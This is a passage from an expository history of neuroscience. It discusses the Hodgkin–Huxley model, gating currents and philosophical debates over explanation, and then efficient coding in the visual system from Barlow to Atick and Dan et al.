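The 1952 work suggested that a component with a large charge moves inside the membrane during a spike, and that several particles have to be in position before an ion can cross. Hodgkin and Huxley found it difficult to avoid the conclusion that a charge moves, but warned that their picture of particles was unlikely to be correct. Over the following decades, physiologists found that ions cross the membrane through channels, and modellers applied the equations to other cells. More recently, philosophers have argued about whether the equations explain the spike.

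### Ions in single file

Hodgkin and Huxley had also asked whether ions cross the membrane independently, so that one ion's chance of crossing does not depend on which others are present. Their sodium currents roughly agreed with this. But a voltage clamp measures only the net current, and a better test is to count the ions going each way. Hodgkin and Richard Keynes did this in 1955, using radioactive potassium and cuttlefish axons. *The Independence Principle* (Hopper and Brown, 2025) describes their experiments.

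The difficulty was that changing the potassium outside an axon also changes its voltage. Hodgkin and Keynes threaded the axon through two holes in a glass capillary about 2 millimetres wide, so that one solution bathed the short stretch inside it and another bathed the rest. Voltage spreads about 10 millimetres along such an axon, so the long outer stretch set the voltage of the short inner one. They could then vary the potassium in the capillary without this difficulty.

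If potassium ions cross independently, the ratio of outward to inward traffic should be

efflux / influx = exp[(V − V_K) F / RT],

which changes tenfold for every 58 millivolts of driving force. Hodgkin and Keynes found that 23 millivolts was enough. To fit their data they had to raise the right-hand side to the power 2.5.

They proposed that the ions pass in single file through a long, narrow pore that holds several at once. To test this, they joined two compartments of ball bearings by a tube just wide enough for one ball, and shook them. If the tube holds three balls, a ball that enters from the left comes out on the right only after three more have entered behind it. Balls from the emptier side rarely get through, because the more frequent entries from the fuller side push them back. With twice as many balls on the left, independent crossing would give two rightward crossings for each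 leftward one, and an exponent of 2.5 raises that ratio to between five and six. That exponent implied up to three ions in the pore at once, and in 1998 X-ray crystallography showed three in a potassium channel.

The 1952 equations still held after this result because they rely on measured conductances and don't require ions to cross the membrane independently. Single-file movement may even partly explain why Hodgkin and Huxley's calculations overestimated potassium exchange during a spike. For a given net outflow, fewer ions move inward through a long pore than would if they moved independently.

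### The gating current

Physiologists call the current produced by the moving charges the gating current. Hodgkin and Huxley did not detect it, but they put an upper limit on its size. At the sodium equilibrium potential, where no sodium current would hide it, they would have noticed a gating current larger than a few per cent of the maximum sodium current.

Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini (2023), in *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating*, recount how others eventually recorded the gating current. Schneider and Chandler published first, in 1973, with a current from the voltage sensors that trigger contraction in frog muscle. A few months later, after an unsuccessful attempt in 1971, Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla reported the gating current of sodium channels in the squid axon. They replaced sodium with ions that cannot pass through the channels and blocked the channels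 with the poison tetrodotoxin. They still had to remove the much larger current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. A capacitor responds to equal positive and negative voltage steps with mirror-image currents, so they alternated the two steps and added the responses to cancel this current. The gating current remained because a negative step hardly moves charges already in their resting position.

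A small, fast current remained, about 2 per cent of the maximum sodium current and practically over before sodium began to flow. Hodgkin and Huxley had argued that this current must exist, and had put a limit on its size, two decades before anyone measured it. Their estimate of six charges was less accurate, since researchers in the 1990s counted about 13 in a fruit-fly potassium channel. Hodgkin and Huxley had also pictured negative charges moving inwards, but the real ones are positive and move outwards, which produces the same current.

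The recordings also contradicted the gating scheme. In the equations, sodium crosses the membrane only where three independent m particles are in position. When the voltage returns to rest, sodium stops flowing at a site as soon as one particle leaves, but the gating current continues until all three have moved back. Sodium current should therefore decay three times as fast as gating current. The measured ratio rarely exceeded 1.2, so the particles evidently do not move independently.

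The other error concerns inactivation, which the equations assign to a separate particle, h, with its own response to voltage. After a depolarization shorter than a millisecond, about as much gating charge returned as had moved out. After one longer than 10 milliseconds, only about a third returned. The shortfall grew in step with the inactivation of the sodium current. Armstrong and Bezanilla then perfused the inside of the axon with pronase, an enzyme that digests protein. This removed inactivation and the trapping of gating charge to nearly the same extent. They proposed that part of the channel protein hangs inside the cell like a ball on a chain and plugs the pore after it opens. On this account, inactivation depends on voltage only because it follows activation. Later structures of sodium channels show the inactivating segment beside the pore instead of in it, so it probably squeezes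 the pore shut.

Where such details matter, modellers replace m³h with a diagram of the states a channel can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The 1952 scheme is one such diagram. It has eight states, because zero, one, two or three m particles can be in position while h is either blocking or not blocking. Only the state with all three m particles in position and h not blocking conducts. The first m particle moves into position at the rate 3α_m, since any of the three may move, the second at 2α_m and the third at α_m. The h particle moves at the same rate however many m particles are in position. A coupled model lets inactivation run faster from the open state than from the closed ones, which the 1952 scheme cannot reproduce with any choice of α_h and β_h.

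### One channel at a time

In the late 1970s physiologists learned to seal a fine glass pipette against a patch of membrane and record the current through a single channel. Sigworth and Neher (1980) did this with sodium channels in cultured rat muscle cells. The current jumped between zero and a fixed level at unpredictable moments. When they added up several hundred records, the total rose and fell smoothly, as the sodium current does across a whole cell.

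The smooth variables of 1952 are therefore averages. If a membrane has N channels and each is open with probability p, about Np are open at any moment, and the typical fluctuation as a fraction of that number is

√[(1 − p)/(Np)].

With p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of open channels is 0.3 per cent of the mean for a million channels, so deterministic equations are very accurate, but it is 30 per cent for a hundred channels, where they are inaccurate.

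Biologists began to clone the channels' genes in the early 1980s. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) describes the structure that several kinds of voltage-dependent channel turned out to share. Each channel has four similar parts, and each part crosses the membrane six times. The fourth crossing, called S4, contains four to seven positive charges, each separated from the next by two uncharged amino acids. S4 is the charged component that Hodgkin and Huxley had inferred from the steepness of their curves. X-ray structures of many channels followed about twenty years after cloning began.

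The potassium channel's four parts match the fourth power of n, and three of the sodium channel's four parts mainly control activation, which matches m³. But the match is partly luck, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power over higher ones for simplicity.

### Other cells, and too many solutions

Hodgkin and Huxley claimed only to have described the short-term behaviour of an isolated squid axon. They thought equations of the same form might apply to other cells, but with very different constants, because the spikes differ so much in shape. In the early 1960s Denis Noble adapted the equations to the Purkinje fibres of the heart, whose spikes last hundreds of milliseconds. He kept the general form of the sodium current, greatly slowed the potassium variable n, and added a second potassium current that decreases when the membrane depolarizes. The model produced the long plateau of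 the cardiac spike and a regular beat but, like the carrier theory of 1949, it produced a realistic spike from partly wrong causes. It had no calcium current, because nobody had yet found one in the heart, so sodium had to sustain a plateau that in a real fibre depends heavily on calcium.

Connor and Stevens (1971) added a potassium current that inactivates, as the sodium current does, to describe neurons in snails and other gastropods. With this current, a neuron's firing rate no longer jumps at threshold. Modellers have since added many other currents, each with its own maximum conductance and gating variables.

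Richard FitzHugh simplified the equations instead. The variable m adjusts so quickly that it is nearly always at its steady value for the present voltage, while n and h change slowly and in opposite directions, so a single variable can stand for both. The FitzHugh–Nagumo model, which is also named after Jin-ichi Nagumo, who built an electronic version, has two equations:

dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + I

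dw/dt = ε(v + a − bw)

Here v is voltage, w is recovery, I is the applied current, a and b are constants, and ε is small. When a stimulus pushes v past threshold, v rises quickly while w barely changes. Then w slowly rises until v can no longer stay high, and v drops back. The whole cycle can be drawn as a loop on a flat graph, which is impossible with four variables. However, w no longer corresponds to anything an experimenter can measure by itself.

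Larger models have a different problem, which is that very different parameters can produce the same behavior. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a circuit of three cells that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. They built more than 20 million versions of the circuit by combining model neurons that had different conductances with synapses of different strengths. About 450,000 versions, with widely differing conductances and synapses, produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals, so a match to the rhythm is weak evidence for any particular set of conductances. Some of this variation probably exists in real animals, since the conductances of the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between crabs.

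Hodgkin and Huxley avoided this problem because they measured each current under voltage clamp and fixed the constants before they calculated a spike. If a modeller instead adjusts a dozen conductances until the voltage looks right, the model fails the test that its parameters be fixed on other data. The general form of the equations also rules out very little, because anyone can add another current, so it is not stringent in Kitcher's sense. Most of the evidence for the 1952 model came from its measured constants.

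### Do the equations explain the spike?

Near the end of the 1952 paper, Hodgkin and Huxley cautioned that the agreement with experiment does not show that their equations are "anything more than an empirical description" of how the permeabilities change over time, and is no evidence for the gating mechanism they had in mind. But in the same passage they considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability in response to voltage are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated.

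These statements are compatible because the cautious one is about why permeability changes and the confident one is about how those changes produce a spike. An account of what the equations explain should fit both.

The philosopher Carl Craver relies on the cautious statement. The argument of Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, can be set out in four steps:

1. A model can predict something accurately without explaining it. Ptolemy's epicycles predict where the planets will appear, but not why they move.
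2. To explain how a system behaves, a model must describe the real parts that produce the behaviour and how they work together.
3. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the equations for n, m and h to fit their curves, without knowing what changed the membrane's permeability.
4. So the equations alone do not explain the spike. Together with what physiologists knew about ions and membranes, they formed a sketch of an explanation, which others completed when they discovered how channels work.

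The first step is surely right. In support of the third, Craver points out that Hodgkin and Huxley could have described the sodium conductance with one variable instead of two, and that a table of numbers would have served as well. Physiologists were wary of mechanisms long afterwards. At the Biophysical Society's meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists routinely asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanism.

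But the conclusion does not follow, because one can know how changes in permeability produce a spike without knowing what causes those changes. The comparison with Ptolemy suits the formulas for α and β well enough, but not the ionic currents. Hodgkin and Huxley had measured, separated and altered these currents by changing the sodium outside the axon, whereas nobody had measured or manipulated an epicycle. Craver partly agrees, since he allows that the equations explain a good deal once someone adds the circuit diagram and the details of membranes and channels. His stronger claim, that the spike was only modelled, not explained, until the channels were known, conflicts with the confident statement.

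Another philosopher, Marcel Weber, defends the model as an explanation, except for its conductance formulas. According to Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, Weber regards these formulas as curve fitting, for which Hodgkin and Huxley later tried to give a physical rationale. This view fits both statements well, but it undervalues what the clamp had established about conductance. When Hodgkin and Huxley lowered the outside sodium enough to reverse the sodium current, its time course stayed the same, so permeability had to depend on the voltage and not on the current. Since the experimenters set the voltage, this is a causal finding by Woodward's standard of intervention, even if the formulas that express it are only good fits.

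Pence argues that the whole model, including the conductance terms, was causal from the start. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote about causes throughout, and many of the model's terms correspond to something an experimenter could change separately. If a distinct particle causes inactivation, for instance, an experimenter could remove inactivation and leave the rest, as Armstrong, Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas did with pronase in 1973. The same experiment suggested that the equations were wrong about inactivation, which is possible only if they made a claim about the world. Pence also distinguishes fitting a standard curve to data from estimating the constants of a mechanism already proposed. The phrase "had in mind when formulating them" suggests that Hodgkin and Huxley were estimating constants, since it puts the mechanism before the equations.

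This is a good reply to the charge that the equations are mere summaries. Pence is less convincing about the cautious statement, which he takes to mean only that the data could not yet decide between first-order and higher-order equations. Hodgkin and Huxley went further and denied that their success supported the mechanism at all. Pence's distinction between two meanings of "action potential" is more convincing. Hodgkin and Huxley explained the action potential if the term means the voltage spike and its known electrical properties, but they had only a sketch if it means everything the molecules do during a spike.

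The philosopher Arnon Levy thinks it is a strength that the equations leave out the molecules. In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, he separates the question of what opens a gate from the question of how a great many gates together produce a spike. The second question can be answered by assuming only that each gate is open or closed, passes one kind of ion, and acts independently of the other gates. Levy therefore regards the equations as an abstraction, which omits detail irrelevant to the question, rather than a sketch with gaps that someone ought to fill. He cites two pieces of evidence that were available in 1952. Hodgkin and Huxley had rejected the carriers they first imagined, and they knew that warming an axon greatly speeds up the rise in sodium conductance but barely changes its maximum, as one would expect if warmth makes gates open faster without adding more of them.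 Single-channel recording later confirmed the picture without any knowledge of the channels' structure. The particles inside a channel turned out not to be independent, but this doesn't undermine Levy's argument, which requires only that the channels be independent of one another.

Levy's account is weaker as history. He acknowledges that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out this picture. Hodgkin recalled that they had begun to think about molecular mechanisms, realized that electrical data could not identify one, and settled for "the more pedestrian aim" of finding suitable equations, so they omitted the molecules out of necessity. The equations would also give the same spike if each patch of membrane changed its conductance smoothly, without gates, so their success in 1952 was not evidence that gates are discrete. Levy describes what the equations came to explain once Sigworth and Neher had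 recorded single channels. The confident statement is easier to support because it mentions only permeability.

Singam and Saraswat side with Craver in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, deposited in December 2025. They argue that explanations matter because they let people manipulate and control things, and that the model lacks some of the details needed to control the spike. They are right that the model is incomplete in this sense. If a mutation alters a sodium channel, physiologists can measure the new rates and use the equations to calculate the new spike, but the equations do not let them work out those rates from the mutation. The equations do give control over much else, such as the effect of changing the sodium outside an axon. Pence points out that if every missing molecular detail counts against an explanation, nobody has explained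 the spike yet, because physiologists still do not know all the important details of how sodium channels change shape.

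## 1954 to 1996: efficient coding in the eye

Hodgkin and Huxley could explain how an axon produces a spike without asking what the spike was for, but Barlow (1961) argued in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* that anyone who studies the senses has to ask about function. Someone who didn't know that birds fly could describe a wing's feathers, muscles and lightness without understanding what they were for. Barlow wanted a short statement of what happens at a sensory relay, meaning the synapses at any stage between the sense organs and the highest levels of the brain. He took his main answer from information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon had developed in the 1940s for telephone lines and other man-made channels.

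### Entropy, capacity and redundancy

Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable the message is. A message that arrives with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a message that was certain to arrive carries none and a one-in-eight message carries three. The entropy of a source is the average over all its messages:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose that a neuron has four response levels that other cells can tell apart. If it uses each level a quarter of the time, every response carries 2 bits. If it uses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the common level carries 0.515 bits and each rare one 3.32, and the average is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.32, or about 1.36 bits. The channel capacity, C, is the most that the four levels could carry, which is 2 bits. Redundancy is the unused fraction of the capacity:

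1 − H/C = 1 − 1.36/2 = 0.32.

A better code can remove some of this waste. Instead of using two binary digits for every response, it can write the common level as 0 and the others as 10, 110 and 111, which lowers the average to 1.5 digits. No information is lost, because a reader can always tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. Shannon proved that no code can get the average below the entropy.

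Redundancy also arises when symbols depend on one another. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, gives figures for written English. With 26 letters and a space, each character could carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. Some letters are much more common than others, which reduces this to 4.03. Each letter also depends on its neighbours (an H often follows a T), which reduces it to about 1.4. English is therefore about 70 per cent redundant, mostly because of the dependence between letters. In the 1950s, television engineers estimated that natural images are more than 90 per cent redundant, because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness.

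None of these quantities has anything to do with meaning. A rare and harmless flicker carries more bits than a common predator.

### Barlow's three hypotheses

The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in 1954 that many facts of perception make sense if perception reduces redundancy. Barlow traced the idea further back, to Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson, who in the late nineteenth century thought that concepts and laws of nature serve "economy of thought". In 1961 Barlow approached the idea as a physiologist and discussed it alongside two other hypotheses about what sensory relays do.

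According to the password hypothesis, relays detect the few stimuli that matter to the animal. Frogs snap at small moving objects, for example, so cells early in their visual system might pick out such objects. Barlow thought the "on-off" cells he had described in the frog's retina in 1953, which respond to changes in light, might do this. He added that the responses Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported in 1959 from the optic tectum, a visual centre in the frog's brain, fitted the animal's behaviour strikingly well.

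Barlow's other alternative was that the rest of the nervous system controls what a relay lets through. He warned that the purpose of such control is easy to misread, and gave an example from muscles. Nerve fibres from the spinal cord adjust the sensors that report a muscle's length, apparently to keep them within their working range. But signals from the sensors also make the muscle contract, so adjusting the sensors moves the muscle to a new length, almost regardless of the load. Someone who studied only the sensors could not discover this.

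Under the redundancy-reducing hypothesis, relays recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Unlike a password detector, which discards nearly all its input, such a relay leaves out only what the rest of the brain could have predicted, much as a newspaper leaves out the fact that the sun set last night. Barlow did not regard the three hypotheses as mutually exclusive, and a relay could perform all three functions.

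To state the redundancy-reducing hypothesis exactly, he assumed that a pathway has F fibres, that time consists of R short intervals per second, that each fibre either fires once or stays silent in an interval, and that there is no noise. If a fibre fires in a proportion p of the intervals, the capacity of the pathway is

C = −FR [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)].

If each second is divided into 100 intervals, a fibre that fires in half of them can carry 100 bits per second, or 2 bits per spike. A fibre that fires in a tenth of them can carry only 47 bits per second, but 4.7 bits per spike. Barlow treated the number of fibres and intervals as fixed, so a relay could reduce redundancy only by using fewer spikes on average. To do this, it would give the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest spikes. Spreading the same information over more fibres needs fewer spikes still. Ten fibres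 can carry 100 bits per second with about 13 spikes in total, while one fibre needs 50. Barlow noted that the sensory cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibres, a point that became important for sparse coding in the 1990s.

His example of a recoding has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose that in any interval both inputs are silent with probability 0.9, A fires alone with probability 0.05, both fire with probability 0.045, and B fires alone with probability 0.005. There are 24 ways to match the four input patterns to the four output patterns without losing information. The codes with the fewest spikes on average assign silence to the most common input pattern and a spike in both output fibres to the rarest, B alone. In one of these codes, A alone makes X fire, and A and B together make Y fire. This reduces the average number of spikes per interval from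 0.145 to 0.105. Although the code was chosen only to save spikes, X fires when exactly one of A and B fires, a relation that neither input fibre signals by itself.

Barlow drew three predictions from the hypothesis. Common stimuli should produce fewer spikes, the recoding should change when the probabilities of the stimuli change, and outputs may correspond to rather complex features of the input. He apologized for discussing no experimental evidence and admitted that he did not know how quickly a code should change. He also wrote that if the nervous system proved inefficient in some well-defined way, this could "quite easily be incorporated into the hypothesis". Because the hypothesis was this flexible, testing it required constraints that were measured separately. Barlow later revised its stress on economy.

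### The fly's response curve

Laughlin found a case simple enough to calculate. Large monopolar cells sit behind the light-sensitive cells of a blowfly's compound eye and signal with graded changes of voltage instead of spikes. They respond to contrast, c = (I − I₀)/I₀, where I is the light at one point and I₀ is the average around it. Their range of response is limited, so a cell that is too sensitive reaches its limit at moderate contrasts and cannot distinguish strong ones. A cell that is not sensitive enough uses only a small part of its range for most contrasts, like the neuron above that used one level 70 per cent of the time.

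To find the best response curve, let o be the response to contrast c. The cell's response falls in a small range do exactly as often as the contrast falls in the corresponding range dc, so

P(o) do = P(c) dc.

If the cell uses all its levels equally, P(o) is constant and equal to 1/o_max, where o_max is the largest response. Then do/dc = o_max P(c), which means that the cell should be most sensitive to the commonest contrasts. Adding up from the lowest possible contrast, −1, gives

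o(c) = o_max ∫₋₁ᶜ P(c′) dc′.

The integral is the cumulative distribution of contrast, the proportion of contrasts in the fly's surroundings that are lower than c. A contrast higher than three quarters of those the fly sees should produce three quarters of the maximum response.

In *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, Laughlin (1981) measured the distribution of contrasts by scanning horizontally across dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. He then recorded from the cells in flies adapted to bright light while he suddenly brightened or dimmed a steady background. He repeated each step and averaged the responses. He reported that these averages lay close to the cumulative distribution over the whole range of contrast.

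The two measurements were independent, since one came from vegetation and the other from an electrode. The theory does not predict the size of the largest response, so the test covers only the shape of the curve, which had no free parameters. The S shape by itself is weak evidence, because any cell that has a limited range and responds in both directions from a background will probably have one. The steepness is better evidence, since the predicted value could easily have been wrong by a factor of two. Laughlin published the calculation and the recordings together, so the prediction was not public before the result.

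He had to choose which habitats to sample and how wide an area to average to get I₀, and the distribution depends on both choices. Using every level equally is best only if noise is negligible or affects all levels equally, so the test used bright light. The calculation also covers only the redundancy that arises when a single cell uses its levels unequally, while most of the redundancy in images comes from the similarity between neighbouring points.

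### Subtracting what the neighbours predict

Many cells in the early visual system have a receptive field whose centre and surround have opposite effects. Light in the centre of an "on-centre" cell's field excites the cell, and light in the ring around it inhibits the cell. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982), in *Predictive coding*, proposed that the surround predicts the signal at the centre by taking a weighted average of the signals from neighbouring receptors. This works because nearby points in natural images tend to have similar brightness. The cell then transmits only the difference between the actual signal and the prediction.

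Meister (2004) gives a simple version for a row of points:

response ≈ I₀ − ½(I₋₁ + I₊₁),

where I₀ is now the intensity at the point itself and the other two are its neighbours. If the intensities along the row are 50, 50, 50, 90, 90, 90, the four inner points give responses of 0, −20, 20 and 0. The uniform areas vanish and the edge stands out.

Subtracting a prediction based on neighbouring points protects the signal from noise that enters later in the pathway. Suppose that two neighbouring points vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9. The best linear prediction of one point's deviation from average is 0.9 times the other's. The difference between the point and its prediction has 19 per cent of the original variance (1 − 0.9²) and 44 per cent of the original standard deviation. The cell can amplify this difference about 2.3 times without exceeding its range, so later noise does less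 damage to fine detail. Blowfly cells both subtract and amplify. Laughlin and Osorio (1989), in *Mechanisms for Neural Signal Enhancement in the Blowfly Compound Eye*, described how amplification and antagonism enhance visual signals between the photoreceptors and the large monopolar cells.

Prediction gets harder in dim light because each receptor's signal is unreliable. A good predictor then averages over more neighbours and gives each one less weight, so the surround should become weaker and more diffuse. Srinivasan and colleagues derived this from the statistics of estimation and reported that the fly's cells behave this way.

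Lateral inhibition was already known. Zettler and Järvilehto (1972), in *Lateral Inhibition in an Insect Eye*, had compared how the blowfly's photoreceptors and monopolar cells respond to light from different angles. Without interaction between neighbouring channels, the two kinds of cell should have had identical response curves. The 1982 theory therefore accounted for a surround that was known to exist, and its riskier predictions were the surround's profile and how that profile changes with light. The predicted profile depends on the correlation between neighbouring points and, more strongly, on the signal-to-noise ratio, both of which can be measured independently of the surround.

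An older explanation was that surrounds sharpen an image blurred by the eye. Srinivasan and colleagues pointed out that their scheme satisfies Barlow's redundancy reduction and, under certain conditions, is equivalent to deblurring. Under those conditions, a good fit cannot favour one explanation over the other.

### Deriving the retina's filter from natural scenes

From 1990 Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich tried to derive the filtering done by the mammalian retina from the statistics of natural scenes. One estimate was that the human eye's photoreceptors collect more than 5 million bits of visual data per second, while studies of reading and visual perception suggested that people take in about 40 to 50. This gap was part of Atick's motive. He reasoned that there must be a bottleneck along the way, and that an efficient code would help signals through it.

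Any image can be built by adding together gratings, which are patterns of light and dark stripes. A grating's spatial frequency, f, is the number of stripe pairs in one degree of the visual field, and the image's power at f is the square of that grating's strength. Field (1987) found that in natural scenes the power R(f) falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency quarters the power, though he acknowledged that his sample of images was small. When low frequencies dominate, brightness changes gradually across the image, and a point's brightness can be predicted from its neighbours'. If the power is the same at every frequency, called a white spectrum, neighbouring points are uncorrelated.

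Suppose that the retina multiplies each grating by a gain K(f), so that the output power is K²R. Atick and Redlich looked for the gain that, at each frequency, minimizes

K²R − ρ log K².

K²R is small when the output cells use little of their range, and the logarithm penalizes a gain so low that information disappears. The constant ρ sets the balance. Differentiating with respect to K² gives R − ρ/K² = 0, so

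K²R = ρ, and K = √(ρ/R) ∝ f.

The output power is the same at every frequency, so the gain must rise in proportion to frequency to cancel the falling power of the scene.

Such a filter cannot go on rising, because the input also contains noise, whose power is about the same at all frequencies. If the signal power is 1/f² and the noise power is 0.01, the two are equal at 10 cycles per degree. At 20 cycles per degree, the whitening filter multiplies power by 400, which gives a signal of 1 and noise of 4. Atick and Redlich therefore assumed that the retina applies a filter M to suppress noise before it whitens the signal. M also includes the blur of the eye's lens. If N² is the power of the input noise and the noise added after M has a power of 1, the same minimization gives an overall gain of

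√ρ · M / √[M²(R + N²) + 1].

At low frequencies the signal is much larger than either kind of noise, so M cancels and the gain rises in proportion to f, as before. At high frequencies the 1 is the largest term in the denominator, so the gain is proportional to M, which falls as frequency increases. The retina should therefore respond best to some middle frequency.

Dimming the light moves that peak to a lower frequency. Photons arrive at random, so noise power grows in proportion to the mean light level, while signal power grows with its square. The frequency at which the two are equal is therefore proportional to the square root of the light level. In the example, if the light is a hundred times dimmer, that frequency falls from 10 cycles per degree to 1. In very dim light the rising part of the curve disappears and the gain is highest at the lowest frequencies.

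This is why the surround should fade. A cell that barely responds to uniform light, which has a spatial frequency of zero, must have a surround whose inhibition nearly cancels the excitation from the centre. A cell that responds best to the lowest frequencies lacks this balance and adds up the light over an area.

Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, also derived two known laws of vision from the same formula. Contrast sensitivity, the reciprocal of the faintest contrast a person can see, is the gain times the light level. At low spatial frequencies the gain is inversely proportional to the light level, so sensitivity stays constant, which is Weber's law. At high frequencies the gain falls only as the inverse square root of the light level, so sensitivity grows as the square root of the light level, which is the De Vries–Rose law. Earlier measurements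 of human vision had shown this change from one law to the other as spatial frequency rises.

The calculated curves agreed well with the contrast sensitivity that F. L. van Nes and Maarten Bouman had measured in people in 1967, at light levels separated by factors of ten. Atick called this "not a fit but a parameter-free prediction", which is too generous. Two constants describe the optical blur, which has been measured separately, but ρ and the strength of the photon noise also had to be set, and Atick gave no independent measurement of either. His stronger claim is that only the light level changes from one curve to the next. This left little freedom to adjust how the curves move as the light dims, so the agreement in that movement is the most convincing part of the comparison.

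The noise filter M is less well justified. Atick admitted that nobody knew what principle determines it in the retina, and he chose a filter that preserves as much information about the scene as possible while keeping the entropy of its output fixed. The calculation also includes only correlations between pairs of points, so it leaves out lines, edges and other structure that involves many points.

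Almost all the facts were known beforehand. Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson had shown in 1966 that cells in the cat's retina lose their preference for middle frequencies in dim light. The result is still use-novel evidence, since Field's spectrum came from photographs of scenes and contained no information about retinas. The theory matches tests of human vision better than recordings from single cells, where the best frequency shifts less as the light dims. Atick replied that the theory describes the whole population of cells, and that treating every cell as identical had made the population's behavior look like a single cell's.

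Atick and colleagues extended the theory to colour to explain a difference between species. The red- and green-sensitive receptors of a macaque have peak sensitivities only about 30 nanometres apart, compared with about 90 in a goldfish, so their signals are much more alike. In the macaque, the difference between the red and green signals is small and noisy, and the noise filter removes its fine detail. The calculation produced cells with red in the centre and green in the surround, or the reverse, as primates have. For goldfish, it produced cells that compare red with green in both the centre and the surround, as real goldfish cells do. But the theorists had to assume the correlation between red and green, because hardly anyone had measured it in natural scenes. For the primate, they also added a rule that no optic nerve fibre should carry a very weak signal. This rule is sensible but needs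 its own evidence.

### Movies for a cat

The theory still lacked a prediction about cells that nobody had recorded under the right conditions. In 1996, Dan, Atick and Reid tested one in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*. The lateral geniculate nucleus is the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. If the early visual system removes redundancy over time as well as space, these cells' spike trains should have a flat power spectrum when the animal watches natural scenes. At low spatial frequencies, the power of the scenes themselves falls roughly as 1/ω², where ω is the temporal frequency (the rate of flicker).

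Dan and colleagues showed films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetized cats for 20 to 60 minutes while recording from single cells. They analysed only X-cells, which respond approximately linearly and which the theory was meant to describe. As a control they used white noise, a random flicker with equal power at every frequency. A flat spectrum during the films would not support the theory if the cells' firing had a flat spectrum whatever the cats saw.

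Between 3 and 15 cycles per second, the spectra of 51 cells during the films were nearly flat, with an average deviation of 10.8 per cent from the midpoint. The spectra of 75 cells during white noise rose with frequency and deviated by 50.7 per cent. Both results follow from a gain proportional to frequency, ω, which multiplies power by ω². This cancels the films' 1/ω² spectrum and makes the flat spectrum of white noise rise with frequency.

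Dan and colleagues checked this explanation cell by cell in a separate experiment. They mapped each cell's receptive field with white noise, then used the map to calculate its response to eight 16-second films. They had to adjust one number per film and cell, a resting rate or threshold, to match the average firing rate. Over 49 cells, the correlation between calculated and recorded responses averaged 0.48, compared with 0.004 when they paired a calculation with the wrong film. The cells' responses to the same film varied from one showing to the next, and averages of alternate showings agreed only slightly better with each other than with the calculation.

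This test comes closest to checking a prediction stated in advance. Theorists had published the whitening hypothesis before the recordings, and the experimenters did not tune any cell's filter to make its spectrum flat. But physiologists already knew roughly how these cells respond to flickering light, so someone familiar with that work might have guessed the result. That guess could have been wrong, because the cells also adjust their gain to contrast, saturate and cannot fire at a negative rate, and any of these could have prevented a flat spectrum.

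The theory did less well below 3 and above 15 cycles per second, where the spectra were not flat. Dan and colleagues attributed the failure at low frequencies to the cells' short memory, since a response that lasts less than 200 milliseconds can do little to suppress slow changes. They attributed the failure at high frequencies to the need to avoid amplifying noise. Both explanations are plausible, and the noise argument came from the earlier theory, but the experiment did not measure the noise, so the upper limit could not be predicted in advance. The cats were also paralysed, so their eyes did not make the normal movements that change the flicker reaching each cell.

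The control experiment also bears on Barlow's prediction that the code should change with the probabilities of the stimuli. The white noise had no redundancy to remove, yet the cells filtered it as though it were a natural scene. Evolution or early development had evidently suited them to natural scenes, and they did not change their filters for the new input during the recording. This does not refute Barlow, who set no timescale for the change. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) still describes responsiveness to the distribution of natural stimuli as the key requirement of the efficient coding hypothesis.

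Dan and colleagues measured redundancy only over time, within single cells. A flat spectrum shows that a cell does not repeat what it signalled a moment earlier, but not whether a neighbouring cell signals the same information.

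## 1996 to 2026: sparse coding, hearing and the limits of efficient coding

The cells that Dan and colleagues recorded send their signals to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Most receptive fields in the retina and thalamus are round, but in V1 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple cells", whose fields consist of parallel strips. Light excites the cell in some strips and inhibits it in others, so the cell responds best to a bar or edge at one angle. Besides being oriented in this way, the fields are localized, meaning that each covers a small part of the scene, and bandpass, meaning that each cell responds to a limited range of spatial frequencies, usually one to two octaves (doublings of frequency) wide. If efficient coding is a general account of early vision, it should explain all three properties.

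### Why decorrelation is not enough

Atick and Redlich's filter removes correlations between pairs of points, but many other filters do so equally well. Take two neighbouring points whose brightness, measured from its average, is x₁ and x₂. Each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. One pair of filters takes the sum and the difference:

u₁ = 0.51 (x₁ + x₂), u₂ = 2.24 (x₁ − x₂).

Another pair subtracts from each point a share of its neighbour:

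u₁ = 1.94 x₁ − 1.22 x₂, u₂ = 1.94 x₂ − 1.22 x₁.

Both pairs produce uncorrelated outputs with a variance of 1. In general, if C is the covariance matrix of the points and the rows of a matrix W are the filters, this happens whenever WᵀW = C⁻¹. Rotating the outputs leaves WᵀW unchanged, so there are infinitely many solutions.

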